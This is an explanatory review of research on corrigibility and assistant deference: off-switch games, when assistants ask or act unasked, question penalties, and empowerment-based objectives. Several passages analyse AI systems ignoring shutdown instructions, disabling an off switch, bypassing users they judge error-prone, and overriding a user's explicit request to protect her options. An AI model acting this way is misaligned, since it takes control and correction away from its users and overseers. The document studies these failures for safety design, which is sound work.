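Δ falls much faster than σ, because harmful actions become rarer and milder as the robot grows more certain. At σ = 0.5, the human would stop about one proposal in 44, and each stop would avert an average loss of only about 0.19. If each consultation reduces the payoff by 0.05, one-twentieth of the action's average value, the robot stops consulting her once σ drops below about 0.85, where it still puts the chance of harming her at 12 per cent.

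The guarantee therefore depends on consultation being little or no burden. In *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022), a household robot asks whether it should shut off each time it is about to pick up a mug, rinse a plate or touch a cushion. This robot would probably never do anything its owner objected to, but it would be so annoying that it would be practically useless. A robot that weighs the burden of asking would skip most of these questions. Freedman and Gleave suspect that people would prefer such a robot, though they doubt that it counts as corrigible.

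A designer might try to strengthen the incentive by making the robot less certain than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues examine this in a version of the game where a designer builds a robot for a customer she has never met. The robot receives a noisy observation of what the customer wants, and the designer can program it to treat this observation as noisier than it is. This increases Δ, but the robot delivers the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence. Extra uncertainty reduces that value more steeply when the robot has more actions to choose from, since it must still work out which one to propose.

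### When the human makes mistakes

People sometimes stop a good action or let a bad one through. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues represent this, as Fern and colleagues do, with a noisily rational human. She allows the action with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

The number β measures how prone she is to error. As β approaches 0, she becomes perfectly rational, and as it grows, her decision approaches a coin toss. With β = 1, she allows an action worth 1 about 73 per cent of the time. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human also bases her decision on a noisy version of her utility.

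If the robot's belief again has mean 1 and consulting the human is free, then with β = 1, Δ is about 0.21 at σ = 2, −0.13 at σ = 1 and −0.23 at σ = 0.5. The robot still defers at σ = 2. At the two lower values of σ it acts without consulting her, although it would have deferred to a rational human.

For a Gaussian belief with mean μ, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues split Δ into two parts:

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C)

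C is the event that the human overrules what the robot would otherwise have done. The second part is the loss the robot would expect if she overruled it at random. The first part offsets this loss because her decision depends on U. This first part grows with the robot's uncertainty and with π′, the rate at which she becomes more likely to allow an action as its value rises. When σ and β are both 1, the first part is about 0.178 and the second about 0.303, which gives the −0.13 above.

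"The Off-Switch Game" gives the example of a toddler travelling alone to preschool in a self-driving car. It would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch, because the car is nearly certain about what it should do and the child could hardly tell whether something was wrong with its driving. The paper adds that the argument clearly does not apply to an adult with a physical disability, since the problem is the child's limited reasoning. The example is persuasive because the car is right about the toddler. But the formula contains only β, the robot's estimate of how often a person errs, so a robot that wrongly gave a competent adult a high β would bypass her too.

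Certainty is the extreme case. If the robot is sure that U is 1, it can only regard a stop as a mistake. With β = 1, proposing is worth 0.73 and acting is worth 1, so it acts. In general, a robot that is certain of the payoff has

Δ = −U × (1 − π(U)) if U is positive, and Δ = U × π(U) if U is negative.

Neither expression can exceed zero, and each equals zero only if the human makes no mistake. A robot that is certain of the payoff therefore defers only if it thinks she never errs. Even then, deferring is only as good as its best alternative.

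Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop the bell curve and the formula for human error, which they consider unrealistic in most situations. They allow any belief about U and any pattern of mistakes, and show that five numbers determine the robot's choice:

- the probability that the action is good
- its average gain if it is good
- its average loss if it is bad
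- the probability that the human decides correctly if it is good
- the probability that she decides correctly if it is bad

These make the value of proposing equal to the gains she correctly allows minus the losses she mistakenly allows. (The printed theorem has an error in the term for losses, but its proof gives this version.) Subtracting the value of acting at once shows that the robot prefers acting to proposing when the gains she would wrongly block outweigh the losses she would rightly block.

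Suppose the user of the travel assistant gives the wrong verdict on one proposal in ten, whichever flight she wants. When the assistant is 90 per cent sure, she would wrongly block gains of 0.36 on average and rightly block losses of 2.34, so it proposes the flight to her. When it is 99 per cent sure, she would block gains of about 0.40 and losses of about 0.23, so it books without asking. It switches from proposing to booking at about 98.3 per cent. If she never erred, it would have a reason to propose whenever it was less than certain, as long as proposing had no drawback of its own.

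Wängberg and colleagues treat a mistaken human as a rational player whose utility function is the reverse of the true one, which turns a cooperative game into one with conflict. They note that a robot won't let a person decide if it considers her too irrational to judge what is good for her, even though its whole purpose is to benefit her. The game's payoffs include no penalty for this paternalism.

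### When the game goes on

The original game ends after one decision, so the robot gives up no later rewards when the human turns it off. Freedman and Gleave extend it to many rounds. Their example has 100 rounds and two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other worth 1. The robot proposes the bad action in the first round, and the human tells it to shut down. The robot correctly concludes that the action is bad. But with 99 rounds left, it does better to stay on, skip a turn and find out about the other action, so it ignores the instruction.

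Freedman and Gleave solve this by letting the human reply "wait", which rejects the proposal without telling the robot to shut down. If the human could have said "wait" but tells the robot to shut down instead, the robot can infer that no remaining action is worth staying on for. This inference again assumes that the human doesn't make mistakes.

That assumption becomes less plausible when the robot proposes long plans, which are harder to judge than single actions. The more errors the robot expects from her, the more readily it disregards her. She could avoid this by approving only small steps, but there would be so many that consultation would again become a burden. In Freedman and Gleave's examples, the robots that fail to obey typically pause or seek more information, and are unlikely to carry out the plan she rejected. They suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree, though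 nobody has established how far this milder failure extends beyond such small models.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that the robot in their game can learn about U only from the human's decision. If it had other sources of information, it might disable the switch, learn more and then decide for itself.

### When each side knows something the other does not

The theorem assumes that the rational human has all the information she needs to judge the action. In practice, the user and her assistant may each have information the other lacks. She may know when her meeting ends, while the assistant knows that the airline has cancelled a flight. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an off switch can be useful even if a robot knows her utility function exactly, because the robot may lack a key fact that she has and choose something she knows to be disastrous.

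*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when the human and the AI each see only part of the situation. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) calls this the most general variant of the game, adapts it, and adds explicit utilities for corrigibility.

In the main example, a user wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant obtains code that works properly on just one version, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

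| User's system | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (the code fails harmlessly) | 5 |

If the assistant always waits for approval, the user has to decide without knowing anything about the code. Running the code is worth −1 on average on version 1.0, so she refuses, and 2 on version 2.0, so she agrees. The average payoff is 1.

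The user and the assistant do better if the assistant runs the older code at once and asks first only when it has the newer code. The user still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, but the average payoff rises to 7/4 because she can now infer from being asked that the assistant has the newer code. This is the unique best pair of policies, and under it the assistant sometimes bypasses a perfectly rational user, even though both pursue the same payoff and asking carries no penalty.

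Garber and colleagues prove that if the human knows everything relevant that the assistant knows, some optimal arrangement has the assistant always defer. If the assistant instead knows everything relevant that the human knows, some optimal arrangement has it never defer. The original game belongs to the first case, because the human knows her own preferences and the robot knows nothing that she doesn't.

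Between these extremes, giving the user more information can make the assistant defer less. Garber and colleagues show this in a variant of the game with three versions of the operating system. When the user can see only the first digit of the version number, the assistant waits for her whichever type of code it has, and the average payoff is 1. When she can see the full number, the payoff rises to 4/3 under the best arrangement, in which the assistant runs one type of code without asking. Her extra knowledge lets them avoid the worst combination of code and version and run the code in every other case, but only if the assistant stops consulting her about that type. In other games, giving the assistant less information also makes it defer less.

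Letting the assistant and the user communicate also has mixed effects. If the assistant can tell the user everything it has observed, it can always defer to her without loss, but if she can tell it everything she has observed, it never needs to defer. Garber and colleagues construct games with limited communication in which giving the assistant one more possible message changes it from always deferring to almost never deferring.

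They don't know how often such cases arise outside constructed examples. They also assume that the assistant loses nothing by consulting the user, that there is only one round, and that the user is rational. Some of the effects persist even when the user draws no conclusions from being asked.

In these games, bypassing the human increases the shared payoff, but Garber and colleagues argue that she may still have reason to object because a payoff function may not capture everything she cares about. The payoffs for deleting files, for example, don't account for a user's wish to approve any code before it runs on her computer.

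## Putting a price on interrupting and on acting unasked

A user may want to approve code before it runs, or to choose her own flight. A designer can make an assistant take account of such wishes by adding a *soft penalty*, a weighted amount that the assistant subtracts from the value of any action that intrudes on the user. The assistant still intrudes when the benefit exceeds the penalty.

### When to stay silent, ask or act

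The idea predates language models. Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) concerns software in which either the person or the program can take the next step. *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (Nathani, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports Horvitz's view that a program should match its interventions to its confidence and to how serious an error would be. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of assistants that act on their own initiative, describes the classic analysis as comparing the expected utilities of doing nothing, opening a dialogue and acting automatically.

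Suppose the assistant in the invented travel example is unsure whether the user wants to travel at all. It finds a conference invitation in her inbox, knows which flight she would take if she went, and assigns a probability *n* to her wanting to go. An unwanted booking is as bad as one for the wrong flight.

| What the assistant does | Worth if she is not going | Worth if she is going | Average |
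|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 6 | 6*n* |
| Asks whether to book | −1 | 9 | 10*n* − 1 |
| Books unasked | −20 | 10 | 30*n* − 20 |

Each average is a straight line in *n*, and the assistant picks whichever line is highest. Asking overtakes doing nothing where 10*n* − 1 = 6*n*, at *n* = 0.25. Booking overtakes asking where 30*n* − 20 = 10*n* − 1, at *n* = 0.95. The assistant therefore stays silent below 0.25, asks between 0.25 and 0.95, and books above that. Tang and colleagues give the general rule. If two actions are worth *u*₁ + *n* × *d*₁ and *u*₂ + *n* × *d*₂, the assistant can switch between them only at

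*n* = (*u*₁ − *u*₂) / (*d*₂ − *d*₁)

The thresholds depend on the user's circumstances. If she is in a meeting and a question lowers her utility by 3 instead of 1, the assistant asks only between 0.75 and 0.85.

This is why Tang and colleagues object to a common design in which the assistant steps in whenever the predicted probability that the user needs help exceeds a fixed threshold. Two users may be equally likely to need a flight but differ in how much an interruption would bother them or how easily they could undo a mistake. The survey also cites research in which a system predicted failures accurately but made results worse by intervening, because an intervention can disrupt a task that would have succeeded.

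They recommend comparing the best available intervention with silence, which includes the chance to step in later. Suppose *n* is 0.8 and the user's meeting ends in an hour. Asking now is worth 5 and never asking is worth 4.8, so a short-sighted assistant would interrupt her. But if the flight will still be available in an hour, asking then is worth 7. The penalty on interruptions makes the assistant wait if it looks far enough ahead to see that it can ask later.

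### Four costs in one utility function

Tang and colleagues extend the classic comparison to language-model agents with a utility for each step:

*r* = *B*_task + β*B*_long − λ_I*C*_int − λ_Q*C*_ask − λ_E*C*_exec − λ_P*C*_priv

The *B* terms are benefits and the *C* terms are costs. β and the four λs are weights that put everything on one scale.

| Term | What it covers | In the travel example |
|---|---|---|
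| *B*_task | Immediate benefit to the task | She has the right flight |
| β*B*_long | Long-term benefit that the user herself endorses | She stays able to plan her own trips |
| λ_I*C*_int | Interruption | A message arrives during her meeting |
| λ_Q*C*_ask | The burden of questions | She reads a question and answers it |
| λ_E*C*_exec | Wrong execution, or undoing it | She has to cancel the wrong flight |
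| λ_P*C*_priv | Loss of privacy | The assistant reads her calendar to guess her plans |

Separating interruption from questioning lets a designer treat a message that needs no reply differently from one that does. It also lets the designer consider a question's timing separately from its difficulty, since even an easy question can come at a bad moment.

None of the four costs covers a correct booking that she never approved. Such a booking involves no question or execution error, and it need not interrupt her or use private information. If she minds not being asked, the designer has to count that as part of long-term benefit or add another term. Tang and colleagues define that benefit as one the user endorses, so a designer could count her independence if she cares about it. They also warn against automatically maximising signs of trust, engagement or acceptance, since people may accept a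 suggestion only because the system makes it awkward to refuse.

The survey offers this function as a language for analysing assistants and does not test an assistant that uses it. It treats permission as a requirement separate from the sum, so no benefit can make up for a lack of permission.

### Who sets the weights

The formula does not specify the weights. Tang and colleagues suggest fixing them before an evaluation begins, so that researchers cannot adjust them afterwards to favour a system. Alternatively, researchers can report each cost in its own units and leave others to weigh them.

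In another method, the user or an institution sets a budget for how much interruption, questioning or loss of privacy is acceptable over time, and the designer looks for penalties that keep the assistant within it. Such a penalty is called a *shadow price*. In the survey's formulation, it is added to any weight the utility function already gives to the same burden. A user may find it easier to say "no more than one question a day" than to say how many units of travel convenience she would give up to avoid a question.

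It can be hard to set a price that makes the assistant ask at a chosen rate, as the travel example shows. Suppose the assistant makes many bookings, each a choice between a morning and an evening flight, and its confidence in the likelier flight is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. With the original deduction of 1 for a question, it asks about 93 per cent of the time. Adding a shadow price of 0.5 reduces this to 90 per cent, and as the price approaches 3 it falls to 73 per cent. Above 3, the assistant never asks, because it does better to leave the booking to the user. To make it ask one time in five, the designer would have to set the price at exactly 3, where asking and leaving the booking to the user are equally good, and have the assistant choose between them at random. Tang and colleagues warn that, under some conditions, prices alone may not keep the assistant within its budgets, so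 the designer has to check the resulting behaviour.

Designers could also try to estimate the burden from how users respond. But an assistant gets feedback when users reject its bad suggestions and none when it stays silent and someone needed help. Tang and colleagues argue that an assistant rewarded for acceptance therefore favours moments when users readily accept help and can overlook people who would have benefited from it.

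Researchers often choose the penalties themselves, then train the assistant and see how it behaves. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues instead let the user set the penalty.

### Penalising the booking or penalising the question

Return to the original choice between a morning and an evening flight, and suppose the designer subtracts λ whenever the assistant books without asking. Booking the likelier flight is now worth 30*p* − 20 − λ, while asking is still worth 9. The assistant books unasked only if

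*p* > (29 + λ)/30

With λ = 0.5, the threshold rises from 0.967 to 0.983, so the assistant accepts at most a 1 in 60 chance of booking the wrong flight, down from 1 in 30. With λ above 1, it prefers asking to booking unasked even when it is certain.

Whether the penalty helps the user depends on what λ stands for. At *p* = 0.975, an unasked booking is worth 9.25 to her on the original payoffs. With λ = 0.5, the assistant asks instead and she gets 9. If being consulted is worth 0.5 to her, the assistant has chosen correctly, because an unasked booking would then be worth only 8.75. If she doesn't care about being consulted, the penalty leaves her 0.25 worse off.

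If λ is removed and the designer, worried about nagging, adds a penalty of 5 on questions, the value of asking falls from 9 to 4. That is below the 6 for leaving the booking to the user, so the assistant behaves just like one that cannot ask. At *p* = 0.9, it would have checked with her if there were no penalty. Now it books without asking, because booking is worth 7, and it gets the flight wrong one time in ten, although the designer wanted it to intrude less. If the user doesn't feel the extra 5 as a burden, she also loses on average, since the booking is worth 7 to her and a question would have secured 9.

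If she feels the burden, perhaps because she is driving, booking without asking is the best option under these payoffs. The assistant behaves the same way whether or not she feels the burden, so nobody can tell from its behaviour alone whether the penalty is well chosen.

A designer who notices the silent bookings might add a penalty λ for those too. With the extra penalty of 5 still on questions, the assistant compares booking with leaving the job to her, and the threshold for booking becomes (26 + λ)/30. Setting λ = 3 restores the original threshold of 0.967. Below that threshold, however, the assistant now leaves the booking to her, which is worth 6, instead of asking her, which was worth 9. The new penalty therefore prevents most of the silent bookings but doesn't bring back the useful questions. Reducing the penalty on questions would prevent those bookings and bring the questions back.

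### Hints for a forgetful user

Penalties can also preserve a person's chance to do something herself. In *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025), an assistant helps simulated users who forget things. The user enters a T-shaped maze, looks at an object in a side room, and then has to walk to the arm of the T that contains the same object. A user with a decay rate of 0.4 has a 40 per cent chance at each step of forgetting each stored sighting of the object.

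The assistant knows where the user should go but not how good her memory is. It can do nothing, remind her of what she saw, or tell her which move to make. Its reward is the task reward minus a cost for the help it gives:

*r* = task reward − *c*(help)

The assistant receives no penalty for doing nothing, a small one for giving a reminder, and a larger one for suggesting a move. Zhu and colleagues justify these penalties by the user's mental load and the computation needed to produce the help, not by the value of her independence. But the smaller penalty for a reminder still gives the assistant a reason to let her work out the move herself when a reminder is enough.

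A hint is worth giving only if it raises the expected task reward by more than the penalty for giving it. A user who remembers the object will reach the correct arm anyway, so even a tiny penalty keeps the assistant quiet. A moderately forgetful user benefits from a reminder just before the turn. For a user who forgets everything immediately, the reminder is far less useful, and the assistant may have to tell her where to go.

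To apply this, the assistant estimates the user's memory from her movements. In simulations where it only watched, the average error of this estimate fell by 90 per cent within 45 steps. The trained assistant rarely helped users with a decay rate of 0.3 or less. It gave much more help to those between 0.4 and 0.8, and relied more on direct instructions at 0.9 and above.

This assistant holds back because of the penalties for interrupting and acting unasked, together with its estimate of how well the user will manage alone. Uncertainty about the goal cannot be the reason, since the assistant knows the goal from the start. If it mistook a competent user for a forgetful one, it could still give many unnecessary hints under the same penalties. The simulated user ignores a suggested move when she is confident, but she always believes a reminder, which a real person might not.

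### Training language models to ask less burdensome questions

In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) penalised an agent for asking questions during reinforcement learning. They used a language model to rewrite precise instructions for software and web-research tasks as vague ones, which cut the average software request from about 194 words to 11. The agent could search for the missing information or ask a simulated user, which was another language model that could see the full instructions.

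The simulated user sorted each question by the effort of answering it, and this determined the reward:

- A question she could answer from the original instructions was low-effort. The agent received a bonus of 0.05 if all its questions were of this kind.
- A question was medium-effort if she had to think about it and then say she didn't know. Each one cost 0.1.
- A question was high-effort if answering it required further work, such as reading code or documentation. Each one cost 0.5.

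The agent also earned separate rewards for completing the task and for respecting the user's stated preferences. Some users wanted short questions, others wanted at least three questions, and some wanted none. If the agent asked a user who wanted no questions, it received a penalty of 1, as large as the reward for a perfect task score.

The training formula limits each attempt's total reward to between 0 and 1, so penalties cannot push it below 0. Suppose a task earns 1 for success and 0 for failure, ignoring other rewards. One high-effort question halves the reward for success to 0.5 but leaves the reward for failure at 0. Asking it therefore raises the expected reward only if it more than doubles the agent's chance of success. A failed attempt scores 0 whether the agent asked one such question or five, so the penalties don't discourage the agent from pestering the user on a task it is going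 to fail anyway.

Sun and colleagues chose the amounts by experiment, to balance asking against excessive questions and to prevent the agent from exploiting the reward. Their preliminary results show the effect on questions:

| Training reward | Average number of questions | Good questions | Share that were good |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty or bonus | 4.65 | 2.39 | 51% |
| Penalties only | 0.81 | 0.72 | 90% |
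| Penalties and bonus | 1.10 | 1.02 | 93% |

The penalties cut poor questions from an average of 2.26 to 0.08. They also removed about 70 per cent of the good ones, and the bonus restored only some of those. An agent may ask a higher share of good questions but still ask too few of them, so that share alone is a poor guide to whether the penalties are the right size.

The task scores give little sign that the lost questions mattered here. In the software test, where the agent had to find which functions in a program needed changing, training with all the rewards raised its score from 38.6 to 56.3 out of 100. The score was 53.4 without the reward for good questioning and 56.8 with task success as the only reward. On web research, the corresponding scores were 26.6, 23.0 and 25.5. Sun and colleagues suggest that unpenalised agents send many weak questions instead of asking about what is blocking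 them. But the differences are small, and training on task success alone gave the highest software score.

Despite the penalties, the trained agent asked at least one question on 100 per cent of software tasks with vague instructions, compared with 50 per cent for the original model. It still rarely asked when instructions were precise. An agent penalised for burdensome questions can therefore still learn to ask more, as long as useful questions carry little penalty and improve the result. The flat penalty of 5 in the travel example applies to useful and burdensome questions alike.

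The measure of user effort also counts a session as high-effort if the agent answers a vague request wrongly without asking anything, because the user then has to find and fix the error. An evaluation that counted only questions would have rated such an agent as undemanding.

Sun and colleagues then recruited 33 people with programming experience to work with three agents on 100 software tasks each. The agent trained with penalties asked questions in 98 per cent of sessions, compared with 35 per cent for the others. Participants thought it asked about the right number of questions in 79 per cent of cases. They rated it 3.75 overall, compared with 3.45 for the model it was based on and 3.79 for GPT-5. It solved 71 per cent of the problems, compared with 70 per cent for the base model and 85 per cent for GPT-5. Because it solved about as many problems as the base model, people seem to have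 preferred it to that model mainly for how it worked with them.

But the agent also asked real users more high-effort questions than the other two did, although such questions had been very rare in training. Some participants complained that it asked generic or excessive questions, and that it kept repeating itself when they couldn't supply a detail. Sun and colleagues attribute part of this to the gap between simulated and real effort. The simulated user had the full instructions, so it could easily answer questions that a person might find hard.

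### Charging for every contact or only for repeated ones

A simpler design charges the same amount each time the agent turns to the user. Yao, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing Forward Pareto Frontiers of Proactive Agents with Behavioral Agentic Optimization*, tested it with the objective

*R* − *wU*

where *R* is the total task reward, *U* is the number of contacts with the user and *w* is the charge for each. They tried three values of *w*. Higher charges could reduce the user's effort, but they could also harm performance, and no value improved both. The researchers argue that so sparse a signal tells the agent to contact the user less without teaching it how to manage with fewer contacts.

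They therefore set *w* to 0 and penalised contacting the user only when an agent did so twice in a row without gathering information in between. They also penalised agents that used up their text allowance by thinking too long. Before this training, the agents learned from examples written by GPT-4o that showed how to keep track of guesses and plan what to find out next.

The tasks were puzzles in which the agent had to discover something hidden, such as the twist in a story. It had up to 15 turns to collect clues or submit answers. Only submitting an answer counted as contacting the user. The penalties therefore discouraged the agent from repeatedly asking the user to check its guesses, but not from asking questions to gather clues.

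The table compares agents built on a model with 4 billion parameters, trained with and without the two penalties.

| Task | User contacts as a share of actions, with penalties | Without penalties | Task score with penalties | Without penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function-Gym | 21% | 38% | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Telepathy-Gym | 19% | 53% | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Turtle-Gym | 29% | 87% | 0.11 | 0.08 |

The penalties reduced contact in all three tasks, while the score rose in two and fell slightly in Function-Gym, where the smaller agents showed the same pattern. Yao and colleagues removed both penalties together, so the comparison cannot show how much of the change came from the penalty on repeated contacts. They report that results stayed stable when they varied the sizes of the penalties tenfold. Penalising a specific unwanted behaviour may therefore require less precise tuning than penalising every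 contact, though three puzzles with simulated users are limited evidence for assistants that book flights or edit files.

### When the agent proposes help unasked

Agents can also burden users with unrequested offers of help. Nathani and colleagues measured this on a simulated phone with 143 tasks. The agent watches what the user does and may propose a plan, but it can carry it out only after the user accepts. The researchers did not train the agents with a penalty, so the results show how often models from 2025 took the initiative without one.

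GPT-5 made proposals on 28 per cent of its turns, and the simulated user accepted 70 per cent of them. Claude 4.5 Sonnet made proposals on only 13 per cent of its turns, and she accepted 78 per cent. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, made proposals about as often, on 14 per cent of its turns, but she accepted only 18 per cent. She ignored most of the others and looked for more information instead, which suggests that the agent had made them too early.

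Suppose each accepted proposal is worth 1 and every proposal, accepted or not, incurs a penalty of 0.5 (both values are invented). Claude's proposals would gain 0.28 on average and Gemma's would lose 0.32. The penalty would rightly stop Gemma from making proposals if Gemma could estimate their chance of acceptance. If it overestimated that chance, it would keep making them, and a higher penalty might also stop more accurate agents.

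The simulated user also doesn't tire. Nathani and colleagues acknowledge that simulated users may not reflect fatigue, mood and multitasking, and that some real people accept proposals without checking them. A penalty tuned on this user would be the same for the tenth interruption of the day as for the first, and a careless acceptance would count as a success.

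## Protecting the user's options and setting limits that benefits cannot outweigh

A flat penalty for booking a ticket without asking is the same whether or not the user can exchange the ticket, even though she loses the choice only if she can't. Designers can instead score the options she still has, so that the penalty depends on what she loses. They can also rule out certain actions, or give deference to the user so much weight that no benefit can outweigh it.

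### Rewarding the options a user has

*Empowerment* measures how much a person's actions can influence the future states of her environment. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE* (short for "Assistance via Empowerment"), use the definition

E(*s*) = max I(*A*; *S*_T | *s*), where I(*A*; *S*_T | *s*) = H(*S*_T | *s*) − H(*S*_T | *A*, *s*)

Here *s* is the current state, *A* is a sequence of *T* actions she might take, and *S*_T is the state that follows. H is entropy, so the difference between the two terms is how much knowing her actions reduces uncertainty about the outcome. The maximum is over all the ways she could choose her actions.

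If every sequence of actions has one certain outcome, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states the user can reach. In the invented travel example, a user who can still book either flight has log₂ 2 = 1 bit of empowerment. If the assistant buys a non-refundable morning ticket, she has 0 bits. If it lets her choose but books the flight she didn't choose 11 per cent of the time, she has about half a bit.

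Du and colleagues add this quantity to the assistant's reward:

*R* = *R*_original + *c* × E_human

*R*_original covers matters unrelated to her particular goal, such as avoiding collisions, and *c* is a weight. The assistant does not need a model of what she wants. In the paper's example, a robot controls four doors, A to D, and the person wants to go through C. A robot that tries to infer her goal mistakes it for B and opens that door instead. A robot that maximises her empowerment opens B and C. It leaves A shut because she is too big to fit through it, and D because it leads to the same place as C.

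Suppose the travel assistant receives a bonus of *c* for each bit the user has just after its move. Asking her or leaving the booking to her leaves her 1 bit. Buying a non-refundable ticket unasked leaves her none, so for moderate values of *c* the assistant buys the ticket only if *p* > (29 + *c*)/30. A flat penalty of *c* would give the same threshold. But if she can exchange the ticket for the other flight, she keeps her 1 bit and the bonus doesn't discourage the booking.

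Du and colleagues simulated a person in the middle of a grid, surrounded by four blocks that only the assistant could move. She always reached her goal with the empowerment-maximising assistant, in 4.8 steps on average. An assistant that inferred her goal from two candidates, one of them correct, also always succeeded and took 2.57 steps on average. When this second assistant treated every square as a possible goal, it succeeded half the time. It failed when it put a block on her goal, because she then waited beside the block and gave it no further clues.

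They also ran a study with 20 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing site. A software copilot that couldn't see the site adjusted the player's commands. True empowerment takes too long to compute during play, so the researchers rewarded the copilot for the spread of positions the craft could reach under random commands. Players landed successfully 33 per cent of the time with this copilot and 17 per cent with one trained without that reward.

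Players landed better with the bonus but did not clearly feel more in control. They rated their control 4.7 out of 7 with the bonus and 3.6 without it, but the difference was not significant once the researchers corrected for the number of questions. Their comments suggested that the copilot steadied the craft and gave them less control over the side thrusters. It increased their influence over where the craft ended up by taking over some of the steering, and some users might not want that trade.

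The designer has to choose the weight, how far ahead to look, and which states count as different. The last choice matters a great deal. If the travel assistant counts each seat as a different state, 100 seats on the morning flight are worth 6.6 bits, while two flights with one seat each are worth only 1 bit.

### Options a user does not want

A person may not care about some of the states she could reach. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses *effective empowerment*, which measures how much the actions she actually tends to take affect later states. The assistant maximises total effective empowerment over time, giving less weight to the distant future.

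High effective empowerment provably guarantees a minimum level of average reward for the user. The proof assumes that she is noisily rational, that she can eventually reach any state, that her possible goals are spread evenly over all states, and that the assistant looks far enough ahead. Since the reward is averaged over all those goals, the result does not guarantee a minimum for any particular user's goal.

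The method did well in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. In a cramped kitchen it scored 91, compared with 69 for an assistant that acted at random and 39 for one that inferred a reward function. But the human cooks were simulated, and real people may behave differently.

Myers and colleagues acknowledge that empowerment can conflict with a person's goals. A couple who have a child can no longer travel as freely, but they wouldn't want an assistant to stop them from having one. The travel assistant can make the same mistake when the user has just told it to buy a non-refundable morning ticket. Buying the ticket is worth 10, while leaving the job to her is worth 6 + *c* because she still has both options. If *c* is above 4, the assistant won't buy the ticket.

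Effective empowerment partly addresses this objection because it excludes outcomes she never pursues. It does not help when she deliberately gives up an option she has often used. Du and colleagues suggest combining empowerment with goal inference, so that the assistant serves her goal when it can identify it and otherwise protects her options. The assistant could then buy the ticket, but it would again depend on an accurate belief about her goal.

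### Stopping where the user has a decision to make

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to an assistant that completes a programmer's code. When her next few words are easy to predict, writing them herself gives her little influence over the program, so the assistant should write them and stop where she has a real choice.

To build the training data, the researchers cut existing programs at random points. For each cut, they found the longest continuation of *i* tokens (words or parts of words) that satisfied

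−log π̂(next *i* tokens | text so far) < η

where π̂ is a language model's estimate of the probability and η is a threshold they chose. They then trained the assistant to write that continuation and no more. With η = 0.32, it continues as long as the whole passage has a probability above about 80 per cent. If the next three tokens have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.3, it writes two of them, with a joint probability of 0.855, and leaves the third to the programmer.

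Eighteen people compared this assistant with an untrained version of the same model limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. For this study the researchers set η to 4, which allows much less predictable passages. Participants preferred the trained assistant 78 per cent of the time. It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 for the other assistant, and they were about half as long. Participants accepted 8.1 per cent of its suggestions, compared with 6.2 per cent of the other's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted.

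People may have preferred this assistant only because it made fewer and shorter suggestions. But in tests with a simulated programmer, it also led to more correct programs than assistants limited to 10 or 20 tokens. All the tests used competitive programming problems, and a language model wrote the programs in the training data.

A person may want to make a decision herself even when it is predictable. Ellis and colleagues expect that future agents could take predictable actions for users automatically. Such an agent might book a morning flight for a user who always flies in the morning. In code completion, a wrong prediction does little harm because the user can reject every suggestion. An assistant that spends her money based on predictions would need a further rule that leaves certain decisions to her, however predictable they are.

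### Whose options

An assistant can also increase its user's options while reducing other people's. The travel assistant could hold seats on both flights until the user decides, leaving fewer for other passengers. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (*When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, 2025) measured this effect in 400 randomly generated grids, where an assistant moved boxes to help a user while a bystander pursued their own goals. The researchers counted a bystander as disempowered if the bystander had less influence over future states with the trained assistant than with one acting at random.

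An assistant that maximised the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 27 to 56 per cent of the grids, depending on what it could do. An assistant that inferred and pursued the user's goal disempowered the bystander in 49 to 96 per cent, with the highest figure when it could freeze the bystander for three steps. Yang and colleagues suspect that it treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with the user's goal. The empowerment assistant already expected the bystander to move randomly when it calculated the user's options, so it had less reason to stop those movements.

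Yang and colleagues tried to remedy this by having the assistant maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In the 106 grids where the bystander had lost out in this test, the change increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the rest. It also significantly reduced the user's reward. A designer therefore has to decide whose options count and how much, and Yang and colleagues note that there is no correct set of weights.

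### Penalising changes in what can still be achieved

A designer can penalise the assistant for changing options instead of rewarding options. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli proposed this in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020). *Attainable utility preservation* uses a set of auxiliary goals, which need not relate to the task, and penalises the assistant for actions that change how well it could achieve them.

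As Yang and colleagues point out, the method measures the agent's own ability to achieve these goals. It protects the user's options only when they coincide with the assistant's. If the assistant locked the user out of her airline account but could still book either flight itself, it would receive no penalty.

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Aran Nayebi extends the penalty to an assistant that can't observe everything. In slightly simplified notation, the penalty is

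(1/*k*) × Σ_i | E_∅[*u*_i] − E_a[*u*_i] |

Each of the *k* auxiliary functions *u*_i gives the state a score from 0 to 1. E_∅ is the average score the assistant expects if it does nothing at this step, and E_a is the average it expects after acting.

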